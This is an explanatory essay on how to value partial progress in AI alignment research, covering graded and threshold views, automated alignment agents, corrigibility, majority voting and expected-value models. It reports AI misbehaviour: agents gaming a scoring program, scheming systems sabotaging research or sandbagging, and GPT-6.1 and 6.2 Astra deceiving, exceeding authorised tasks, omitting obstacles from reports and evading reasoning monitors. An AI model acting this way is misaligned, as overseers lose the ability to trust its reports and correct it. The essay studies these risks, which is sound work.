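2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions have not become significantly worse.
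5. The agent posts the result to a forum, where the other four can build on it.

The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. If training raises a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. Each benchmark is therefore a possible bottleneck, even though the study measures partial improvement.

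The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and methods still worked when the team applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, they also reduced misbehaviour under Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to bring out a model's faults. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

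For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six people closed 20% on average. These averages exaggerate the agents' advantage, because Anthropic puts their lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

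The agents sometimes cheated. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent had to address all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. This also departs from the simple arithmetic of independent measures, which assumes that a new measure never undoes an earlier one.

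The study supports the graded view for faults that people already know how to measure, but it offers much less evidence about catastrophic risk. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, and that the methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The team first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that on harder problems, where success depends on human judgement, research by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious undetected errors.

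### In proportion to what?

There is more than one way to measure the size of partial progress. Consider two agendas that work on separate sources of risk:

| | Risk from this source now | Risk after the agenda | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 12% | 9% | 3 | 25% |
| Agenda B | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% |

Agenda A is twice as valuable as Agenda B in percentage points, but B is three times as effective by the share of remaining risk it removes. B also does better in nines, adding 0.6 against its own source of risk while A adds about 0.12.

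For someone who wants the lowest total risk, percentage points are the right measure and A is the better choice. Shares are still useful for describing a method. Two people who put the risk from a given source at 50% and 5% may agree that a method would remove a quarter of it, even though they disagree tenfold about how many percentage points that is. But comparing shares across sources of different sizes favours small problems that are easy to fix. Chen and colleagues report shares of gaps on benchmarks, so we can't tell which fix prevents more harm from the fact that one closes 96% of its gap and another closes 26%.

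The choice also affects the shape of the success curve. If the reduction is *D* × *x*, as in the simplest graded view, half the work gives half the benefit. If each measure instead removes a tenth of the remaining risk, earlier measures contribute more than later ones. The first five of ten measures then take the risk from 20% to 11.8%, which is 63% of the total benefit.

### Researchers who do not add up

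Nate Soares objects to measuring progress by the total amount of work. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a skilled team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers with a promising vision tend to start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one.

He makes a related point with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 parallel years but brings AI forward by two years, 90% of the work is done, but success is impossible because AI now arrives in 24 years, before the 25-year pieces can be finished.

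Soares expects studies of how current models behave to be mostly parallel, and work that needs new concepts to be mostly serial. He thinks fields such as physics and mathematics often advance by building on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation can replace them. If alignment needs several rounds of this, a rush of talent and money in the last five years will not be enough.

In the August 2026 study, the agents' work did add up to some extent, because they could read one another's results. When the team removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the team ran each version only once. AI researchers might also shorten the serial part. If they could think ten times as fast as people, a 25-year problem would take them two and a half years.

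But this evidence comes from the kind of work Soares already considers parallel. The agents worked toward benchmarks and mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a single technique. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on harder failures, which may appear only after a model has worked for days and may take many long experiments to observe.

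A better reply is that the graded view depends on reductions in risk adding up, even if researchers' efforts do not. Soares's model counts only a completed theory as success, so it assumes that the 900 years of parallel work are worthless without the 100 years of serial work. If some of the parallel work makes AI systems safer in the meantime, it has value even if nobody ever completes the theory. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the serial work is unnecessary, and that in this case ten modest measures would cut the risk from 20% to 7%. The measures then reduce expected risk by 0.3 × 13, or about 4 percentage points, even if they achieve nothing otherwise. Any risk added by leaving less time for serial work must be subtracted from this figure, which is why Soares objects most to safety research that also advances capabilities.

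## The view that only passing a reliability threshold counts

In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it grows until an operator limits it. Raising the average from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore makes the reactor work, while the much larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9 does not.

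People who hold the threshold view think alignment may have a critical level because AI systems will help to align their successors. A reliable enough system would leave its successor with fewer faults than it had, and the successor would do the same for the next one. A less reliable system would pass on more faults than it fixed. Either outcome could come about through the research AI systems do, or through their willingness to let people correct them.

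### A minimal viable product for alignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In alignment, this would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that alignment may not be one they can solve once and for all. Building a useful research assistant is a smaller goal that could still lead to a full solution.

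Such an assistant could have faults. It would not need internet access, and it could withhold some of what it knows as long as it was sometimes helpful. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things at once. Leike also thought judging an idea is often easier than having one, so researchers could ask for many ideas and keep the best. If each idea independently has a 5% chance of being good, the chance of at least one good idea in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

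Researchers still have to pick out the AI's good ideas. Suppose 5 out of 100 ideas are good, and researchers accept all of those and 10% of the bad ones. On average they will accept 5 good ideas and 9.5 bad ones, so about two thirds of what they accept is bad. If they accept only 1% of the bad ideas, 84% of what they accept is good. How reliable the AI has to be therefore depends on how well people can check its work.

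In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith develops Leike's idea and sets a higher standard. His "alignment MVP" is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares it with a "humans-only path", on which people work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could succeed on the humans-only path could also build an MVP first and finish with its help. But people might manage to build an MVP and still be unable to align a superintelligence without its help. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard the humans-only path would be, and now thinks that this was the wrong question.

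He also worries about time, because if AI systems speed up capabilities work while safety depends on slow and scarce human researchers, those researchers will probably not finish soon enough.

Carlsmith distinguishes an MVP from a complete handoff, after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. People can still supervise an MVP, perhaps by letting the research run and stepping in only when they find a problem. The threshold can be lower for a supervised MVP than for a complete handoff, because reviewers will catch some of the MVP's mistakes.

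### How the plan could fail

An MVP may not be enough. Carlsmith considers the possibility that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve alignment. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. The research might also be enough in principle, but the developer might not give it enough time, computing power, staff or attention.

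Developers may also fail to get an MVP at all. Their AI systems may not be capable enough, though Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do expert-level alignment research. A capable AI could be scheming, in which case it might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform. An AI that isn't scheming could still fall short, because alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and because adapting an AI to a particular job takes a lot of tedious work.

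Carlsmith looks most closely at evaluation. An AI might cheat on its developers' tests, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Leike had argued that this problem is not specific to AI: if people cannot recognise a good proposal from an AI, even with help from other AI systems, they will not recognise a good one from a human either. A partial answer in Carlsmith's essay is that people judge research by both its content and the process that produced it. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but may not have it for an AI. They then have to rely more on the content, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is any good.

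He is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He would automate this research first and use it to improve methods of supervising AI systems and detecting scheming. Those methods would then help with conceptual research, where often the best check people have is to think hard about an argument. If he is right, there isn't a single threshold for handing over research, because an AI could be reliable enough for experiments long before it is reliable enough for conceptual work. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures were doing the kind of work that is easiest to check, since a program scored every method they tried.

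Leike was also concerned that an AI very similar to an MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. He thought developers would very likely automate AI research anyway, in which case work on an MVP would not change the overall pace.

### Systems that help people correct them

Even an AI that does no alignment research could help people find and fix its faults. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people work out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of their resources. He argues that an AI that is corrigible enough will tend to become more corrigible.

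Christiano argues that an agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of what people want would pass on the distortion. A corrigible AI prefers successors that share *people's* preferences. It may be wrong about some of these, but it can still predict that people would want its errors corrected. Christiano describes the result as a broad "basin of attraction". He compares AI systems that design their successors to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the path after a small misstep, whereas the more pessimistic view puts them on a balance beam.

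Whether small errors are harmless depends on why the AI accepts correction. Christiano favours an AI that switches off when people press the shutdown button because they want it to switch off at that moment. Such an AI only has to predict that people want the button to work and do not want to be deceived, which he considers fairly easy. Another AI might let people switch it off only because it shares their long-term goals and expects correction to serve them. A slight difference in goals would give that AI a reason to resist, so small errors would no longer be harmless.

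Christiano grants that his argument is informal and that some small changes to an AI's design would take it out of the basin. He also accepts that an AI that learns corrigibility in training may fail to apply it reliably, and that corrigibility does not protect against this type of failure. Yudkowsky also worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle for it to reconsider.

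Other researchers doubt that being close is enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) notes that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, and proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts such changes. One critic of Christiano imagined an AI that decides to always help its supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt a certain other person. The exception seems harmless because it will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this story was made up, but said that the argument for the basin seemed to rest on a made-up story too. The critic's more practical objection was that training could keep an AI in the basin if people could measure how corrigible it is, but corrigibility is partly about motives, which are hard to measure.

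### Why repeated checking creates a threshold

Majority voting is a simple example of a process that makes good systems better and bad systems worse. Suppose three AI systems answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a probability *e* of being wrong, and people accept the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two systems are wrong, which has a probability of 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three are, which has a probability of *e*³. The total probability is 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

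An error rate of 10% therefore falls to 2.8%, one of 40% falls to 35.2%, and one of 50% stays the same. But an error rate of 60% rises to 64.8%, because the systems are then more likely to outvote a correct answer than an incorrect one.

People can repeat the process by taking a vote among three panels of three, then among three groups of nine, and so on. The table shows the error rate of the final answer.

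| One system | 3 systems | 9 systems | 27 systems | 729 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.0016% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

With 729 systems, the success curve is close to a step. Reducing each system's error rate from 60% to 55% only lowers the final error rate from 99.8% to 92.3%, while reducing it from 55% to 45% lowers the final error rate to 7.7%. The first improvement would have achieved little by itself, even though the second would have been impossible without it or something similar.

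The step is this steep only because there are six rounds of voting. Near 50%, one round multiplies an improvement by 1.5, and six rounds multiply it by about 11. If AI systems go through only one or two rounds of aligning their successors before superintelligence arrives, the curve will be much closer to the graded one. The position of the step also depends on the votes being yes-or-no. In the earlier example, an AI was useful when only 5% of its ideas were good, provided researchers could recognise the good ones.

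All these figures assume that the systems make errors independently, but copies of the same model probably will not. If three systems are always wrong on the same questions, voting leaves their error rate at 10%. In an intermediate case, every system might get the same 4% of questions wrong, and each might independently get 6.25% of the rest wrong. Each system is still wrong 10% of the time, but a panel of three is wrong 5.1% of the time instead of 2.8%, and no panel, however large, can get below 4%. Scheming systems would be worse, since they could deliberately agree on a wrong answer. But if no two systems are ever wrong on the same question, a panel of three is always right. Developers who want to rely on AI systems that check one another therefore have good reason to make those systems as different as possible.

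### How high to set the bar

Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, but his threshold for success is very low. In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic because he thinks developers are not on course to meet even this threshold.

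At the other extreme, Stuart Russell demands that AI become millions of times safer. If the risk starts at 20%, a millionfold reduction brings it down to 0.00002%. In nines of safety, Yudkowsky asks for 0.3 and Russell for about 6.7. A research programme that reduced the risk to 1% would easily meet Yudkowsky's standard, but the remaining risk would be 50,000 times higher than Russell's standard allows. It is also hard to show by testing that a system meets such a strict standard.

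Yudkowsky and Russell compare AI with different things. Yudkowsky expects almost everyone to die if nobody succeeds, so for him a gamble with even odds is a large improvement. Russell compares AI with risks that society already accepts. The right threshold depends on what happens if the developer waits. A 40% risk may be worth taking if the alternative is a 90% risk, but not if the alternative is a ten-year delay.

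### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies already make some release decisions with a threshold. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This description is qualitative, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model was.

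Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had apparently done very well in this area. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task that might lead it to go outside its intended scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for users. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. A model can therefore meet the threshold on one test of scope and look worse than an older model on another.

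Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also keep it within its permitted scope. If release required meeting a bar on each property, progress on persistence could not make up for the regression on scope.

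Users got no benefit from the model, as the threshold view would predict, but OpenAI did not treat the work as worthless. It planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then OpenAI had also cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them. It had paused that training because of an incident that did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra.

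GPT-6.2 Astra is not obviously much more reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Reporting to the user had been one of GPT-6.1 Astra's weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

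### Does a safe handoff require solving the core problem?

Wentworth rejects the plan of handing alignment research over to early AI systems. In his 2025 exchange with Greenblatt, he called it a recipe for "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. He argued that a handoff is safe only if people can tell slop from good research and the AI's more powerful descendants stay aligned. He thinks meeting these two conditions is the core of the problem of aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who can hand over the research safely has already done the hard part. If Wentworth is right, the threshold for a handoff is so close to a complete solution that the threshold view and the binary view would value most agendas alike.

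Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that aliens would get everyone killed through slop, and that with humans it would depend on the details. His concession about humans means that people can sometimes entrust a problem to others without having solved it first, as long as they have a reason to trust whoever takes over.

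Greenblatt thinks people could find such a reason for AI. They could examine the AI's judgement, taste and reasoning in other kinds of work and decide whether these are good enough, without having to verify that each piece of alignment research will still work for far more advanced systems. This is close to what Carlsmith calls evaluating the process. Greenblatt estimates that using today's strategies carefully and laboriously, with many experiments, could reduce the risk from handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and says he could be persuaded of a considerably lower figure. A 25% chance of catastrophe would meet Yudkowsky's threshold but is more than a million times higher than Russell's allows.

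Wentworth found this hard to imagine. He asked whether Greenblatt expected a vastly superhuman AI to run on neural networks and think in human language, and said he could not name a current alignment technique that would plausibly work on such an AI. Greenblatt agreed that the most advanced systems will very likely use something other than machine learning. But he thought developers might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up current methods. He added that they could stick with those methods so that today's tools still apply, even if another approach were more competitive. Wentworth accepted that somebody could try this, but thought it very unlikely and was unsure that it would work even in principle.

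Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree most about whether good judgement on tasks that people can check is evidence of good judgement on tasks they cannot. If it is, people can find out whether an AI is ready for a handoff before they know how to align a superintelligence. Otherwise, an AI could pass every check and still produce slop when it works on aligning a superintelligence. Experiments can provide some evidence, for example by giving AI systems hard research questions whose answers the experimenters know but the systems do not. Good results would support Greenblatt's position for systems at that level, but they would do less to answer Wentworth, who is worried about research that has to remain valid for kinds of systems nobody has built yet.

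## How each view changes an expected-value estimate

Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about where the threshold for a safe handoff lies. Funders still have to estimate what another researcher-year is worth, without knowing where the success curve has a step or whether it has one at all. This uncertainty makes estimates under the binary, graded and threshold views more similar than their definitions suggest, but the estimates still differ for risky projects and for agendas that depend on one another.

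### Marginal value and the position of the step

Suppose an agenda's full success would cut the risk of catastrophe by *D* = 5 percentage points, and the research is divided into a hundred equal steps. On the graded view, each step removes 0.05 points of risk. On the binary view, the first 99 steps remove nothing and the last removes all 5 points. On the threshold view, if 60% of the research is enough to reach the threshold, the 60th step removes all 5 points and the others remove nothing. The total reduction is 5 points on every view, and the views differ only in how they divide it among the steps.

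An evaluator who does not know where the threshold is can assign a probability to each possible position. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a fraction *x* of the research is enough. The expected reduction in risk is *D* × *F*(*x*), and additional research increases it by *D* times the probability that the threshold lies within the added fraction. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then *F*(*x*) = *x* and the expected reduction is *D* × *x*, which is the graded formula. Before any results come in, someone who is sure there is a threshold but has no idea where it is should therefore make the same estimate as someone who holds the graded view.

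The estimates differ again when we know more about where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 90%, the first 60 steps are worth nothing by themselves, each of the next 30 is worth about 0.17 points, and the last ten are worth nothing.

On the threshold view, learning that the system has not yet reached the bar also raises the value of the next step. Suppose half the research is done and tests show that the system has not passed. The bar must then lie in the second half, so the next step has a 2% chance of reaching it and is worth 0.1 points, twice the graded figure. After 90 unsuccessful steps, the next one is worth 0.5 points. By then, most of the benefit has already arrived on the graded view, while all 5 points are still to come on the threshold view.

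People who hold the binary view know that the step is at 100%, but they rarely know how much work it takes to get there, and that uncertainty has a similar smoothing effect.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of posts on how to value work on such problems. The first, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, uses examples including fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. It defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of work needed to solve it completely, and assumes that any smaller amount achieves nothing.

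Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple approximation for cases where people cannot even guess the difficulty to within a factor of ten. They choose a lowest plausible difficulty *a* and a highest plausible difficulty *b*, and assume that every doubling in between is equally likely to bring the solution. If *z* is the work done so far and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

- The chance of success by *z* is ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).
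- The chance that the next unit of work brings success is 1 / (*z* × ln(*b*/*a*)).
- The same chance, given that *z* units have not brought success, is 1 / (*z* × ln(*b*/*z*)).

Suppose alignment would take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. The last two columns show how many percentage points the next researcher-year adds to the chance of success.

| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Next year adds | Next year adds, if no success so far |
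|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.0014 | 0.0043 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.0003 | 0.0029 |

By 1,000 researcher-years, the work has covered one of the three factors of ten, so the chance of success is one third. If people know that the problem is still unsolved, they can rule out every difficulty below 1,000, and the next researcher-year's contribution to that chance rises from 0.014 to 0.022 percentage points. With *D* at 5 points, that year would reduce risk by about 0.0011 points, or 11 microdooms. The higher figure applies only if people would have recognised a solution. Otherwise, the extra year might go to a problem that is already solved, so the lower figure applies.

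The table also shows how far average value can exceed marginal value. The first 1,000 researcher-years add an average of 0.033 percentage points each, more than twice what the next one adds before anyone knows the results. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* reports this kind of average, with 5 million years of life saved by each of 2,500 researchers. In the model behind the table, 500 researcher-years have 70% of the chance of success that 1,000 have, which supports the commenter's objection to *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*.

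### How much the difficulty matters

With a range of 100 to 100,000, each doubling of the total work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same figure as its baseline. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten more doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to gain an expected 10%. The post argues that few problems people seriously consider fall outside this 100x range.

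The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to the assumed upper limit on difficulty. Raising that limit a thousandfold, from 100,000 to 100 million researcher-years, reduces what the next year of work adds to the chance of success after 1,000 unsuccessful years by only 60%, from 0.022 to 0.009 percentage points. A version of the model with no upper limit, based on the Pareto distribution, gives the next unit of work a chance of success of α/*z*, where *z* is the amount of work already done and α describes how quickly high difficulties become less likely. In this version too, the value of work is inversely proportional to the amount already done.

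All of this holds only if an early solution is plausible. One commenter on the 100x post called the logarithmic curve "essentially an ignorance prior", which people should abandon once they know something about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

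The post also makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, and another commenter linked this to MIRI's position that it sees no promising angle on the core of AI risk. If that position is right, the current 1,000 researcher-years are well below the lowest plausible difficulty, and one more year has almost no chance of succeeding by itself. The binary view gives the same estimate as the graded view only for people who think a solution could come soon.

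Cotton-Barratt notes that one part of a problem, the bottleneck, may account for almost all the difficulty, in which case *z* should include only work on that part. If 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years went to the bottleneck, and the range of 100 to 100,000 describes the bottleneck alone, another year there adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success and another year elsewhere adds nothing. The binary view can therefore justify a much higher value for work on the bottleneck than the graded view can.

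### Problems that are unsolvable or solved anyway

The formulas assume that a solution exists. In the discussion under Cotton-Barratt's opening post, a reader raised the possibility that none does, and the reply was to multiply the value by the probability that the problem is solvable. That probability falls as work continues without success. Suppose it starts at 80%. The chance that the problem is solvable but still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years is 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%, and the chance that it is unsolvable is 20%. If no solution has been found by then, the probability that the problem is solvable is 53/73, or about 73%, and the next researcher-year adds 0.016 percentage points to the chance of a solution instead of 0.022.

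The estimate also depends on what other people will do. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work on a solvable problem usually brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. If a field does *R* units of work a year, one extra unit brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years. That unit is worth roughly *p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*b*/*z*)), where *B* is the benefit of having the solution for a year, *z* is the work done so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total work reaches *b*. For fusion power, he guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by 100 times the work done so far. Each extra dollar would then bring about $22 of benefit.

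Alignment differs from fusion if a solution has to arrive before dangerous AI does. An extra researcher-year then matters only if the field would otherwise fall just short at the deadline. Suppose the field has done 1,000 researcher-years without success and will do another 4,000 before the deadline. The extra year matters if the difficulty is between 5,000 and 5,001 researcher-years, which has a probability of 1 / (5,000 × ln 100), or 0.0043 percentage points. That is a fifth of the probability for a field that stops now. In the worked example, the extra year is worth about 2 microdooms instead of 11.

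### Fields with many separate problems

Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument about fields in which researchers solve one problem after another. Suppose five equally valuable problems take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 researcher-years, and researchers solve the easiest first. They finish the problems after a total of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 researcher-years, so each doubling of the total lets them solve about one more problem. More generally, he expects roughly logarithmic returns when the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single problem is worth far more than the rest.

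The resulting curve has the same shape as the curve for a single problem of unknown difficulty. For a single problem, the smooth curve describes the forecaster's uncertainty about a result that is still all or nothing, whereas in a field of many problems the benefits actually arrive gradually. A funder who expects gradual benefits and sees none after several doublings has reason to doubt the forecast. A funder betting on a single solution has learned much less, because they expected no benefit before the breakthrough.

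Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model, or a mixture of the two models, for fields where one discovery would be much more valuable than any other. Wentworth's claim that alignment has a bottleneck implies that alignment is such a field, while Greenblatt's picture of many small components fits the other model. The commenter who described the logarithmic curve as an ignorance prior thought that genuinely gradual returns were significantly less common.

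### Chickens, T-shirts and thresholds

Philosophers have argued about the same smoothing step in the ethics of buying meat. Shelly Kagan (2011) considered a butcher who orders another batch of chickens only after selling a certain number, *T*. Most purchases don't affect the order, but a shopper who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order for *T* more chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) calls such steps "chunky impacts".

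Budolfson (2018) replied in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that the expected effect of one purchase need not equal the average effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying a T-shirt leads to about one more being printed. But someone who knows Richard's sales history can be almost certain that the total will not be exactly 18,001. Because the unsold stock acts as a buffer, the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero.

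Mösenbacher's *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen* distinguishes periodic thresholds from single ones. The butcher's threshold recurs after every *T* sales, so no shopper is very far from the next one. A reliability threshold for a handoff may occur only once, and the alignment field, like Richard's business, can be a long way from it.

But Richard's sales start from zero each month, while research accumulates. A researcher who works when the field is at 20% still raises the total it will eventually reach. The value of that work depends on how close the final total will be to the bar. Suppose our estimate of how much of the problem the field will have solved when time runs out follows a bell curve centered on about 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows what one extra step of 1% is worth, again with *D* at 5 points.

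| Research needed to reach the bar | Added chance of passing, in percentage points | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The graded view gives 0.05 points in every row. It undervalues the extra step by a factor of four when the bar is where the field is likely to end up, and overvalues it by a factor of several hundred when the bar is at 90%. Someone who thinks the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 would average over those positions and get 0.05 again. Budolfson's objection therefore applies to people who have good evidence about both the bar and the field's prospects. Wide disagreement about both suggests that few people in alignment have such evidence.

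*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that the strongest reasons for an individual not to bother are usually reasons for the whole group not to bother either. This holds if the field will end up far below the threshold, since everyone's work is then wasted, but not if it will end up far above. In that case an extra researcher adds almost nothing, even though the field as a whole has removed 5 points of risk.

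### Safe progress and gambles

Suppose a funder can choose between a project that will certainly solve 40% of a problem and one with an even chance of solving 80% or nothing. Both solve 40% on average. The table shows the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points.

| View | Certain 40% | Even chance of 80% or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold, 30% of the research is enough | 5 | 2.5 |
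| Threshold, 60% is enough | 0 | 2.5 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 |

A funder who holds the graded view has no preference between the safe project and the gamble. On the threshold view, the safe project is the better choice if the threshold is 30%, because it meets the threshold and the gamble might not, but if the threshold is 60%, only the gamble could meet it. On the binary view, neither project achieves anything, but adding a small chance of a complete solution to either one would make it the better choice.

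Uncertainty about the bar reduces these differences. A funder who thinks that bars at 30%, 60% and 100% are equally likely gives each project an expected value of 1.67 points, and so has no preference either. If early progress is worth more than later progress, however, a certain gain is better than a gamble. In the earlier example of ten safety measures, doing five for certain gives 63% of the benefit, while an even chance of doing all ten or none gives 50% on average. If the bar is more likely to be high than low, later progress is worth more and the gamble is better.

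### Agendas that need or replace one another

The value of an agenda also depends on whether the others succeed. Suppose three agendas each have an independent 20% chance of success, and a grant would raise one of them to 30%. If alignment requires all three, the chance of solving it rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If any one of them is sufficient, the chance rises from 48.8% to 55.2%, a gain of 6.4 points, which makes the same grant 16 times as valuable. On the graded view, if each agenda contributes a third of the benefit, the grant adds an expected 3.3% of the total benefit, whether or not the others succeed.

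The comparison reverses when the other agendas are likely to succeed. If each has a 90% chance, the grant adds 8.1 points when alignment requires all three to succeed and 0.1 points when one is enough.

Dependence also affects where the money should go. Suppose the three agendas have 10%, 50% and 90% chances of success, and a grant can raise any one of these by 10 percentage points. The table shows how much the grant adds to the overall chance of success.

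| Agenda that gets the grant | All three required | Any one sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 4.5 | 0.5 |
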